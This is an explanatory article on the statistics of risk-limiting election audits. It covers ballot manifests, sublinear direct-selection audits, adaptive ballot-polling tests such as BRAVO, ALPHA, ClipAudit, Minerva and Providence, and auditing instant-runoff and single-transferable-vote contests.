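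In November 2026, Georgia hand-counted more than a million ballots to audit 20 contests, including all the statewide and congressional ones, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Texas began its first mandatory risk-limiting audit that month, under a law from 2021. The audited contests included the Senate race, where James Talarico beat Ken Paxton by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. For a lead that wide, a ballot-polling audit with a 5 percent risk limit needs to sample about 420 of the roughly ten million ballots on average.

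### Counting the ballots before the audit

When the sample is that small, preparing the manifest can be most of the work. An auditor who draws ballots at random has to know how many are in each batch, and cannot rely on the voting machines for these counts because the audit is supposed to check those machines. The safe method is to count the ballots in every batch by hand, which does not require reading the votes.

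Even small errors in the manifest can ruin an audit. Fuller, Harrison and Russell's 2026 paper on sublinear audits gives an example with two batches. One contains 49 ballots, all for the reported winner, and the other contains 51, all for the reported loser. If a false manifest swaps the two sizes, the auditors will draw from the first batch 51 percent of the time. On average, their sample will show the reported winner ahead by 2 percent, when that candidate actually lost by 2 percent.

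Fuller and colleagues estimate that setting up and counting the ballots takes about three seconds per ballot, or nearly 14,000 hours for California's 16 million ballots. Narrowing the lead from 3 percent to 0.5 percent adds only 38 hours of retrieving and reading ballots. The total work therefore grows in proportion to the number of ballots cast, even though the sample size does not. In a "sublinear" audit, the total work grows more slowly than the number of ballots.

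Their solution is to audit the manifest by sampling as well:

1. Officials weigh or measure each batch to find its approximate size, to within about 5 percent, without relying on the voting machines.
2. They check these figures against the machines' own counts, which rules out large errors in any batch.
3. They draw some batches at random, with larger batches more likely to come up, and count the ballots in them exactly.
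4. If every one of these counts agrees closely with the machine's count, they use the machine's figures as the manifest.

The reasoning is the same as in a comparison audit without errors. If badly misreported batches held a substantial share of the ballots, the random draw would probably have included one. Some inaccuracy may remain, so the auditors reserve part of the risk limit for it and treat the reported lead as somewhat smaller than it is. This makes the main sample larger. In a California comparison audit with a 3 percent lead, it rises from 263 ballots to 836, but officials count only about 21,000 ballots for the manifest. The whole audit takes about 32 hours, which reduces the work by a factor of 438, compared with a factor of 27 for ballot polling. These figures come from simulations and assumed working speeds, so the savings in a real election could be quite different.

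Fuller and colleagues also address a problem that keeps many places from using comparison audits. When voters feed their own ballots into a scanner, the ballots drop into a bin in no particular order, to protect the secrecy of the vote. Even if the scanner prints an identifying number on each ballot, finding the ballot for a given record means searching through half a batch on average. They suggest instead drawing a paper ballot at random, reading its number and looking up the matching record.

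This creates an opening for fraud. If several ballots have the same number, they all lead to one record, and other records can then describe votes that exist on no ballot at all. The auditors would never draw such a record. They therefore also check that no two sampled ballots have the same number. A sample of k ballots contains about k²/2 pairs, so repeated numbers show up fairly quickly, just as shared birthdays do in a small group of people. Apart from constants, the required sample is the larger of

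ln(1/α)/μ and √(N ln(1/α)/μ),

where N is the number of ballots cast.

The second term is usually larger. It rises by only about 41 percent when the margin halves, whereas a polling sample quadruples. In a congressional district with 354,000 ballots and a lead of 0.5 percent, direct selection needs about 30,000 ballots. To have a 90 percent chance of finishing in one round, Minerva, a newer ballot-polling test that Fuller and colleagues use for comparison, would need as many ballots as there are in the district. In Connecticut, with 1.7 million ballots and a lead of 1 percent, direct selection needs 55 percent fewer ballots than Minerva. Direct selection's advantage shrinks as the electorate grows, because the sample for ballot polling does not depend on N. Ballot polling needs fewer ballots when the lead is wide. Both methods use the same setup, so auditors can choose between them after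 they see the reported margin.

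## Designing an audit when the margin is unknown, wrong or hard to compute

The audit sample sizes given so far assume that the reported margin is correct and that an auditor can calculate it directly from the tallies. Either assumption can be wrong. If the reported margin is wrong, the audit still meets its risk limit, but it may require a full hand count instead of a sample of 600 ballots, even when the reported winner really won.

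### When the winner won by less than reported

Suppose A's reported share is 55 percent, but A has only 52 percent of the votes on the paper ballots. BRAVO, the standard ballot-polling test, multiplies the evidence for A's win by 1.1 for each vote for A and by 0.9 for each vote for B. A typical sample of 100 ballots has 52 votes for A and 48 for B, which multiplies the evidence by 1.1⁵² × 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.90. The evidence for A's win falls by about 10 percent per 100 ballots, even though A leads in the sample.

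The break-even point is a true share of 52.5 percent, halfway between a tie and the reported result. The table gives the average sample size at a 5 percent risk limit, for draws with replacement.

| A's true share | BRAVO set to the reported 55% | BRAVO set to the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 600 ballots | 600 ballots |
| 54% | 1,000 | 940 |
| 53% | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 52% | no finite average | 3,700 |

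An error of one percentage point has almost no effect on the audit, but an error of three can ruin it. Even at 52 percent, about 54 percent of audits reach the threshold through chance fluctuations in the evidence, mostly early on. The rest continue until someone orders a full count.

Rivest gives a similar example in his 2017 paper on the ClipAudit method, with a reported share of 70 percent and a true share of 60, but he overstates the problem when he writes that BRAVO would very probably end in a full recount. Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020) calculated in *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* that, with those shares in a contest of 20,000 ballots, BRAVO would stop within 2,000 draws in 83 percent of audits. That figure fell to 37 percent when BRAVO was set to 55 percent and the true share was 52.

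### Updating the estimate as ballots come in

Stark's *ALPHA* (2022) replaces the fixed share with an estimate, η, that the auditor revises before each draw. A vote for A multiplies the evidence by 2η and a vote for B multiplies it by 2(1 − η), so BRAVO is the special case in which η always equals the reported share. One way to choose η is to treat the reported share as if it came from d extra ballots:

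η = (d × reported share + votes for A so far) / (d + ballots so far).

The auditor also keeps η slightly above one half. With d = 100 and a reported share of 55 percent, η starts at 0.55. After 1,000 ballots with 520 votes for A, η is 575/1,100, or about 0.523. The factors are then about 1.045 and 0.955, which are close to the best ones for a true share of 52 percent. The evidence therefore tends to rise again.

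The risk limit holds even if η is a poor estimate. In a tie, the next ballot is equally likely to be for A or B, so the average factor is half of 2η + 2(1 − η), which equals one for any η. If A lost, the average factor is at most one because η is at least one half. Ville's theorem therefore applies as it does for BRAVO.

This works only if the auditor chooses η before seeing the ballot it applies to. Huang and colleagues tried a test they call MaxBRAVO, which uses the share that best fits the whole sample, including the ballots being tested. They had to raise the threshold from 20 to about 62 to keep the risk at 5 percent in their 20,000-ballot contest.

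In simulations with a reported share of 55 percent and a true share of 52, *ALPHA* examined an average of 4,732 to 5,660 ballots, depending on the settings. At least one BRAVO run passed 10 million ballots. ALPHA's averages are 26 to 51 percent higher than BRAVO's would be if the auditor knew the true share, which seems a modest increase for an auditor who doesn't. When the reported share is exactly right, BRAVO has the smaller expected sample.

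ALPHA also handles sampling without replacement, which BRAVO in its usual form does not. As ballots are read, the auditor recalculates the share of the unread ballots that A would have if the contest were tied. If 60 of the first 100 ballots in a contest of 1,000 are for A, a tie would require A to have only 440 of the remaining 900, or 48.9 percent. Each further vote for A is then slightly stronger evidence that A won.

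If the winner's reported share is 55 percent, an official can plan to check about 600 ballots and keep staff in reserve for 5,000, in case the true share is 52 percent. The official can only guess how likely the larger number is, because it depends on how badly the machines may have miscounted.

### Stopping on the sampled lead

Another approach leaves out the reported margin altogether. Rivest (2015), in *DiffSum*, proposed a rule that fits on an index card. If the sample contains a votes for the reported winner and b for the opponent, the audit stops when a is larger than b and

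(a − b)² > c(a + b).

The constant c is the number of digits in the number of ballots cast, plus an allowance that sets the error rate. With no allowance, the highest error rate in Rivest's simulations was 22 percent. An allowance of 2 reduced it to 10 percent, and an allowance of 4 to 4 percent. A contest with 50,000 ballots and a 10 percent limit on the error rate therefore has c = 5 + 2 = 7. The auditor starts with 24 ballots and adds more until the rule is met or every ballot has been read.

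Those error rates come from 10,000 simulated ties for each setting. Nobody had proved that they hold in general, and Rivest later acknowledged that DiffSum is not provably risk-limiting, despite the word "risk-limiting" in the paper's title.

Rivest (2017), in *ClipAudit*, put the idea on firmer ground. ClipAudit stops when

a − b > β√(a + b),

which is DiffSum's rule with β in place of √c. In a tied election, the lead in a sample of t ballots has a standard deviation of about √t, so β says how many standard deviations ahead the reported winner must be. At a 5 percent risk limit, β is 3.0 for a million ballots. A single test at a sample size fixed in advance would need only 1.64, but ClipAudit checks after every ballot.

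β also has to increase with the size of the electorate. At a 5 percent risk limit, it is 2.24 for 100 ballots and 3.04 for three million. No fixed β would work for unlimited sampling, because the lead in a tied race would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √t.

If β is set so that exactly 5 percent of tied elections pass, then provably no wrong outcome has more than a 5 percent chance of passing, because a tie is the hardest wrong outcome to detect. The values of β themselves come from simulating a million tied elections for each entry in Rivest's table, which leaves a random error of about 0.02 percentage points of risk.

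Rivest also fitted a formula to the table, but the formula is less safe to use. Huang and colleagues calculated the risk exactly for 20,000 ballots and found that the formula gave a risk of 5.1 percent instead of 5 percent. Their audits switched to a full count after 2,000 ballots, and sampling more ballots first could only have increased the risk. Rivest offers a second, more cautious formula with a larger constant.

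If the true lead is a share μ of the votes, the average sampled lead after t ballots is μt, so ClipAudit should stop after roughly β²/μ² ballots. For a million ballots that is 9/μ², compared with 6/μ² for BRAVO when the reported margin is right. The formula somewhat overestimates the sample size, because a chance run of votes for the winner can end the audit sooner. In Rivest's example with 50,000 ballots, a 60–40 split and a 10 percent risk limit, the formula gives 165 ballots, while ClipAudit's simulated average was 143 and BRAVO's was 119.

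Huang and colleagues compared several methods fairly by adjusting each method's threshold until a tied election passed as close to 5 percent of the time as possible. The contest had 20,000 ballots, and an audit that had not stopped after 2,000 went to a full hand count. The averages do not include the ballots examined in those full counts.

| Method | Audits that stop if the true share is 52% | Average sample at 55% | At 60% | At 70% |
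|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAVO set to 51% | 55% | 791 | 384 | 190 |
| BRAVO set to 55% | 37% | 562 | 196 | 85 |
| BRAVO set to 70% | 9% | 1,592 | 530 | 37 |
| ClipAudit | 33% | 639 | 169 | 45 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 35% | 637 | 172 | 46 |

The Bayesian audit starts by treating every vote share for A from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and it stops when the probability that A lost is small enough. Because that probability is not the same as the risk, Huang and colleagues had to set the threshold for it at about 0.2 percent to keep the risk at 5 percent.

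They recommend BRAVO when the margin is known approximately, and ClipAudit or the Bayesian audit when it isn't. The table supports this. ClipAudit has the smallest average sample at 60 percent and comes fairly close to the smallest at 55 and 70 percent. BRAVO set to 70 percent works very well in a landslide but is almost useless in a close race. They also note that the choice among reasonable methods matters less than how officials have organised and stored the ballots.

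With any of these rules, an official doesn't know beforehand how many ballots the audit will take. Without a reported margin, officials usually plan for a narrow one. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* gives a lead of about 0.5 percent as a typical worst-case assumption. At a 5 percent risk limit, that means about 240,000 ballots for BRAVO and 1,200 for a comparison audit that finds no errors.

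### Using one round to plan the next

Fetching ballots one at a time and recalculating after each is impractical, so auditors draw them in rounds of hundreds or thousands. Used this way, BRAVO can require more ballots than necessary. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with rounds of 20 ballots in which the evidence passes the threshold for stopping at the 22nd ballot, drops below it by the 40th, and is still too low at the 60th. An auditor who checks only at the end of each round doesn't stop until the 80th. Recording the order in which ballots are drawn would avoid the extra draws but add work.

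The Minerva test uses only the totals at the end of each round. BRAVO compares the probability of the exact sample under the reported share with its probability in a tie. Minerva makes the same comparison for the probability of getting *at least* this many votes for A without having stopped in an earlier round. The audit stops when that probability is at least 1/α times as high under the reported share as in a tie.

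With a reported share of 55 percent for A, a 5 percent risk limit and a first round of 600 ballots, BRAVO checked at the end of the round needs 330 votes for A to stop, while Minerva needs 323. If the reported share is right, Minerva's lower threshold raises the chance of finishing in one round from 52 to 73 percent.

The lower bar is still safe. In each round, the audit is at most α times as likely to stop if the election is tied as it is if the election was reported correctly. The audit can stop only once, so its chances of stopping in each round add up to at most one if the election was reported correctly, and therefore to at most α if it is tied.

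Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2021), in *Minerva*, used state results from the 2016 presidential election to calculate how large a first round must be for an audit with a 10 percent risk limit to have a 90 percent chance of finishing in that round. Athena, a close relative of Minerva, needed about half as many ballots as BRAVO when BRAVO was checked at the end of the round, and 15 to 29 percent fewer than BRAVO when the ballot order was recorded. They also report that officials can already use Minerva in Arlo, the most widely used audit software.

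However, the proof requires the auditor to fix the sizes of all the rounds before the audit begins. It does not cover choosing the size of the second round based on the first sample, which an auditor would naturally want to do after a disappointing first round.

Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski (2023), in *PROVIDENCE*, removed the condition. Their test multiplies BRAVO's ratio for the earlier rounds by Minerva's ratio for the new ballots alone. They prove that the risk limit holds even if an adversary chooses each round's size after seeing all the earlier samples.

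Suppose the first 600 ballots contain 312 votes for A, or 52 percent, when the reported share is 55. BRAVO's evidence is then about 0.54, so the second round must multiply it by about 37 to reach 20. By the normal approximation, a 90 percent chance of finishing in that round requires about 2,900 new ballots if A's true share is 53 percent, 6,400 if it is 52, and 26,000 if it is 51. The auditor can't tell from the first round which share is right, because its estimate has a margin of error of 4 percentage points. The auditor therefore has to guess the size of the second round, but a wrong guess only makes the audit take longer.

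A wrong reported margin also matters less when rounds are large. Suppose the winner's reported share is 55 percent but the true share is 52 percent. If the auditor draws 5,000 new ballots, Providence stops with a probability of about 81 percent, compared with 11 percent for BRAVO checked at the end of the round. In a sample that large, an electorate with a 55 percent share would almost always give the winner enough votes to stop the audit. The test therefore checks whether a tie could plausibly have produced the new votes, and the reported share hardly affects the result.

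Broadrick and colleagues found in simulations that Providence needs about as many ballots as Minerva. They also tried it in a pilot audit in Rhode Island. Providence is meant for officials who want the least total work, and the smallest sample may not achieve that. Their planning model therefore counts the effort of starting each round and retrieving each box, as well as the number of ballots.

### Instant-runoff margins

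In an instant-runoff election the tallies can be perfectly accurate and still not show the margin. Take 10,000 ballots in the same proportions as the example near the start:

| Ballots | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | A | none |
| 3,100 | B | C |
| 2,900 | C | A |

As before, C drops out and A wins the last round by 6,900 votes to 3,100. The margin of victory is only 100 votes, even though half of A's lead in the last round is 1,900. Moving C to first place on 100 of B's ballots makes B and C tie for last place, and C wins if B then drops out.

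An auditor who relied on the last round would need only about 40 ballots on average to confirm that A beats B, but that would not confirm that A won. Suppose 101 ballots ranked C first and B second, but the machines recorded them as B first and C second. C would be the rightful winner, but A would still beat B head to head on the paper ballots, so the audit would almost certainly approve the wrong result.

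The true margin is the smallest number of ballots that must change to produce an elimination order with a different winner. Finding it means calculating the minimum number of changes for each such order and taking the lowest result. With ten candidates, there are nearly 3.3 million such orders, so checking them one by one is slow.

In 2011, Thomas Magrino, Ronald Rivest, Emily Shen and David Wagner published a search that avoids most of this work. It builds each elimination order backwards from the last round. Fixing only the last few candidates gives a lower bound on the number of changes, because adding earlier eliminations cannot reduce the number needed. In the example, any order in which B beats A in the last round requires at least 1,900 changes. Once the search has found an order that needs only 100, it can discard every order with that ending. Michelle Blom and colleagues later tightened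 the lower bounds, so the search can discard more orders sooner. It can still take exponential time in the worst case, as expected from Xia's hardness result.

If the search takes too long, an auditor can safely plan with its best lower bound on the margin, because underestimating it only means reading more ballots than necessary. The last-round figure is dangerous because it can overstate the margin, which could lead the auditor to read too few.

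Anand Sarwate, Stephen Checkoway and Hovav Shacham showed in 2013 how to use such margins to audit rules other than plurality, including the Borda count and instant-runoff voting. Under any rule, if changing the winner takes at least M changed ballots, a wrong outcome means that at least M of the n machine records are wrong. As in a comparison audit of a plurality contest, the auditor then needs a sample of about ln(1/α)/γ ballots if no errors turn up, where γ = M/n. In the example, γ is 1 percent, so 300 ballots are enough at a 5 percent risk limit. This simple form of the method counts every misread ballot as a possible threat to the outcome, even if the machine only confused two candidates who had no chance of winning.

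### Turning an outcome into averages

SHANGRLA, a framework that Stark published in 2020, breaks an election outcome into simple statements that together imply it. For each statement, every ballot receives a score of zero or more, and the statement is true exactly when the average score is above one half.

To check that A beat B under plurality, auditors score a ballot 1 if it is for A, 0 if it is for B, and ½ otherwise. If 530 of 1,000 ballots are for A and 470 are for B, the average is 0.53. To check that A won more than two thirds of the valid votes, they score a valid vote for A as ¾, any other valid vote as 0, and an invalid ballot as ½. If every ballot is valid, the average is ¾ of A's share, which is above one half only if that share is above two thirds.

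An auditor can test all the statements with the same sampled ballots, using ALPHA or a comparison test. Each test can use the full risk limit, for the same reason as in a BRAVO audit with several losers.

RAIRE, by Blom, Peter Stuckey and Vanessa Teague, finds suitable statements for instant-runoff elections. It uses two kinds. One is that a candidate has more first choices than there are ballots ranking some rival higher, which means that the candidate cannot drop out before that rival. The other is that one candidate leads another after a given set of candidates has dropped out. Two statements are enough in the example:

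- A has more first choices (4,000) than there are ballots ranking B above A (3,100). A therefore cannot drop out before B, so B cannot win.
- B has more first choices (3,100) than C (2,900), so B cannot be the first to drop out. C could win only if B dropped out first, so C cannot win either.

The lead is 900 ballots in the first statement and 200 in the second. A comparison audit that finds no errors needs about 70 ballots for the first and about 310 for the second, so the whole audit takes about 310. Ballot polling would need about 9,000 draws for the second statement, nearly as many as there are ballots.

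Usually several sets of statements would prove the same outcome, and RAIRE looks for the one that should need the least auditing. Any such set also gives a lower bound on the margin of victory. One changed ballot can reduce the lead in any statement by at most two, so the number of changed ballots needed to change the winner is at least half the smallest lead in the set. In the example, the smallest lead is 200, so the bound is 100, which equals M.

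San Francisco tested SHANGRLA in a pilot audit of an instant-runoff contest in November 2019. Officials who have a machine record of every ballot can run RAIRE before sampling to find the smallest lead and plan the audit from it. They still have to guess how many errors the audit will find. Without individual ballot records, they cannot calculate the leads. AWAIRE, which Stark and three colleagues published in 2023, is designed for that case. It tests many possible statements at once and shifts weight to the ones that the sampled ballots support.

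A single statement with a narrow margin can greatly increase the number of ballots an audit must read. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) tests statements about which lists receive the last few seats in Israeli parliamentary elections. For the 2021 election, its batch-comparison method had to read 85 percent of the ballots because of one statement with a margin of 367 ballots. Without that statement, the audit would have finished after about 32 percent. For the 2020 election, the hardest statement had a margin of 3,042 votes, or 0.07 percent, and required 35 percent of the ballots, while a batch version of ALPHA required 99 percent.

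### Several seats at once

Single transferable vote, which fills several seats from ranked ballots, is harder still. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, which is just over a quarter of the votes when there are three seats. Any surplus passes to the voters' next choices at reduced weight. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated. Small differences in when candidates are elected or eliminated can change who wins.

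*Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Heitzmann, 2026) describes a 2012 Scottish council election with 3,689 voters and three seats. Henry Anderson reached the quota in the third round with 0.37 votes to spare. Two rounds later, Alan Jack stayed ahead of Wilma Lumsden by 14 votes and went on to take the last seat. Yet Jack would have lost that seat to Lumsden if just one voter who ranked Anderson first and Jack second had ranked Jack first and Anderson second. Without that vote, Anderson would have missed the quota in the third round, picked up more votes in a later round, and passed on a larger surplus, much of it to Lumsden, who belonged to the same party.

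The Meek rule, a variant of single transferable vote, prevents this kind of accident. Winners can continue to receive votes, and the rule recalculates in each round how much of every vote they keep, so it doesn't matter exactly when somebody wins. Under this rule, the same ballots elect Lumsden instead of Jack, and the smallest margin the audit has to confirm is about 47 votes.

Heitzmann's audit, published in February 2026, can confirm the winners without confirming every round. The auditor first chooses a *least auditable margin*, the smallest gap in votes that the auditor expects to be able to confirm. A computer then maps every course the count could take if the reported order could be wrong wherever the gap is smaller. If every course ends with the same winners, the auditor only has to show that the true count follows one of them. In one Portland district in 2024, for example, two candidates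 tied for last place with 1,141 votes each. The tie makes no difference because both soon drop out, whichever goes first.

The table gives results for contests that Heitzmann recounted under the Meek rule. The last column shows the smallest sample size at which more than 90 percent of simulated comparison audits confirmed the winners, with a 5 percent risk limit and errors in 2 percent of the records.

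| Contest | Candidates | Least auditable margin | Ballots sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland District 1, 2024 | 16 | 532 votes (1.2%) | 1,077 |
| Portland District 2, 2024 | 22 | 2,000 (2.4%) | 311 |
| Portland District 3, 2024 | 30 | 400 (0.5%) | 2,839 |
| Portland District 4, 2024 | 30 | 2,000 (2.6%) | 421 |
| Australian Capital Territory, 2019 | 17 | 2,000 (0.7%) | 1,364 |
| Northern Territory, 2025 | 17 | 4,800 (4.4%) | 134 |

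(For Portland's District 4, Heitzmann also gives a figure of 386.)

The closeness of the race limits the smallest auditable margin in District 1, while computing power limits it in District 3. The District 3 race was not close, and auditing a margin of 9,000 votes would have required only 102 ballots, but with 30 candidates the map became too large to build. Heitzmann gets the figure of 102 by dropping the weakest candidates before the analysis, a shortcut that no one has yet proved valid.

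The results for Australia's six states depend on the same shortcut, and they treat each state as electing three senators instead of the usual six. Most of the samples are encouragingly small, such as 1,337 ballots out of five million for New South Wales in 2025. The exception is Tasmania in 2022, with a least auditable margin of 227 votes and a sample of 91,136 ballots, a quarter of the total.

Small electorates are the hardest to audit. Of 881 Scottish council elections, averaging about 5,200 voters each, 675 needed a sample of at most 30 percent of the ballots, and another 107 could not be audited even with half. When the records contain no errors, the number of ballots needed depends mainly on the least auditable margin as a share of the vote, so auditing a 1 percent margin requires a far larger fraction of the ballots in a small electorate than in a large one.

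The risk limit in these audits is also less certain than in BRAVO or ALPHA. Heitzmann proves that the tests for the individual steps combine safely, but the tests rely on normal approximations, which are not exact for a finite sample. None of the elections used the Meek rule. Under the rule they used, the map would need a separate branch for each point at which a candidate might win a seat. In Portland's District 4, Olivia Clark's election alone corresponds to more than four million places on the map.
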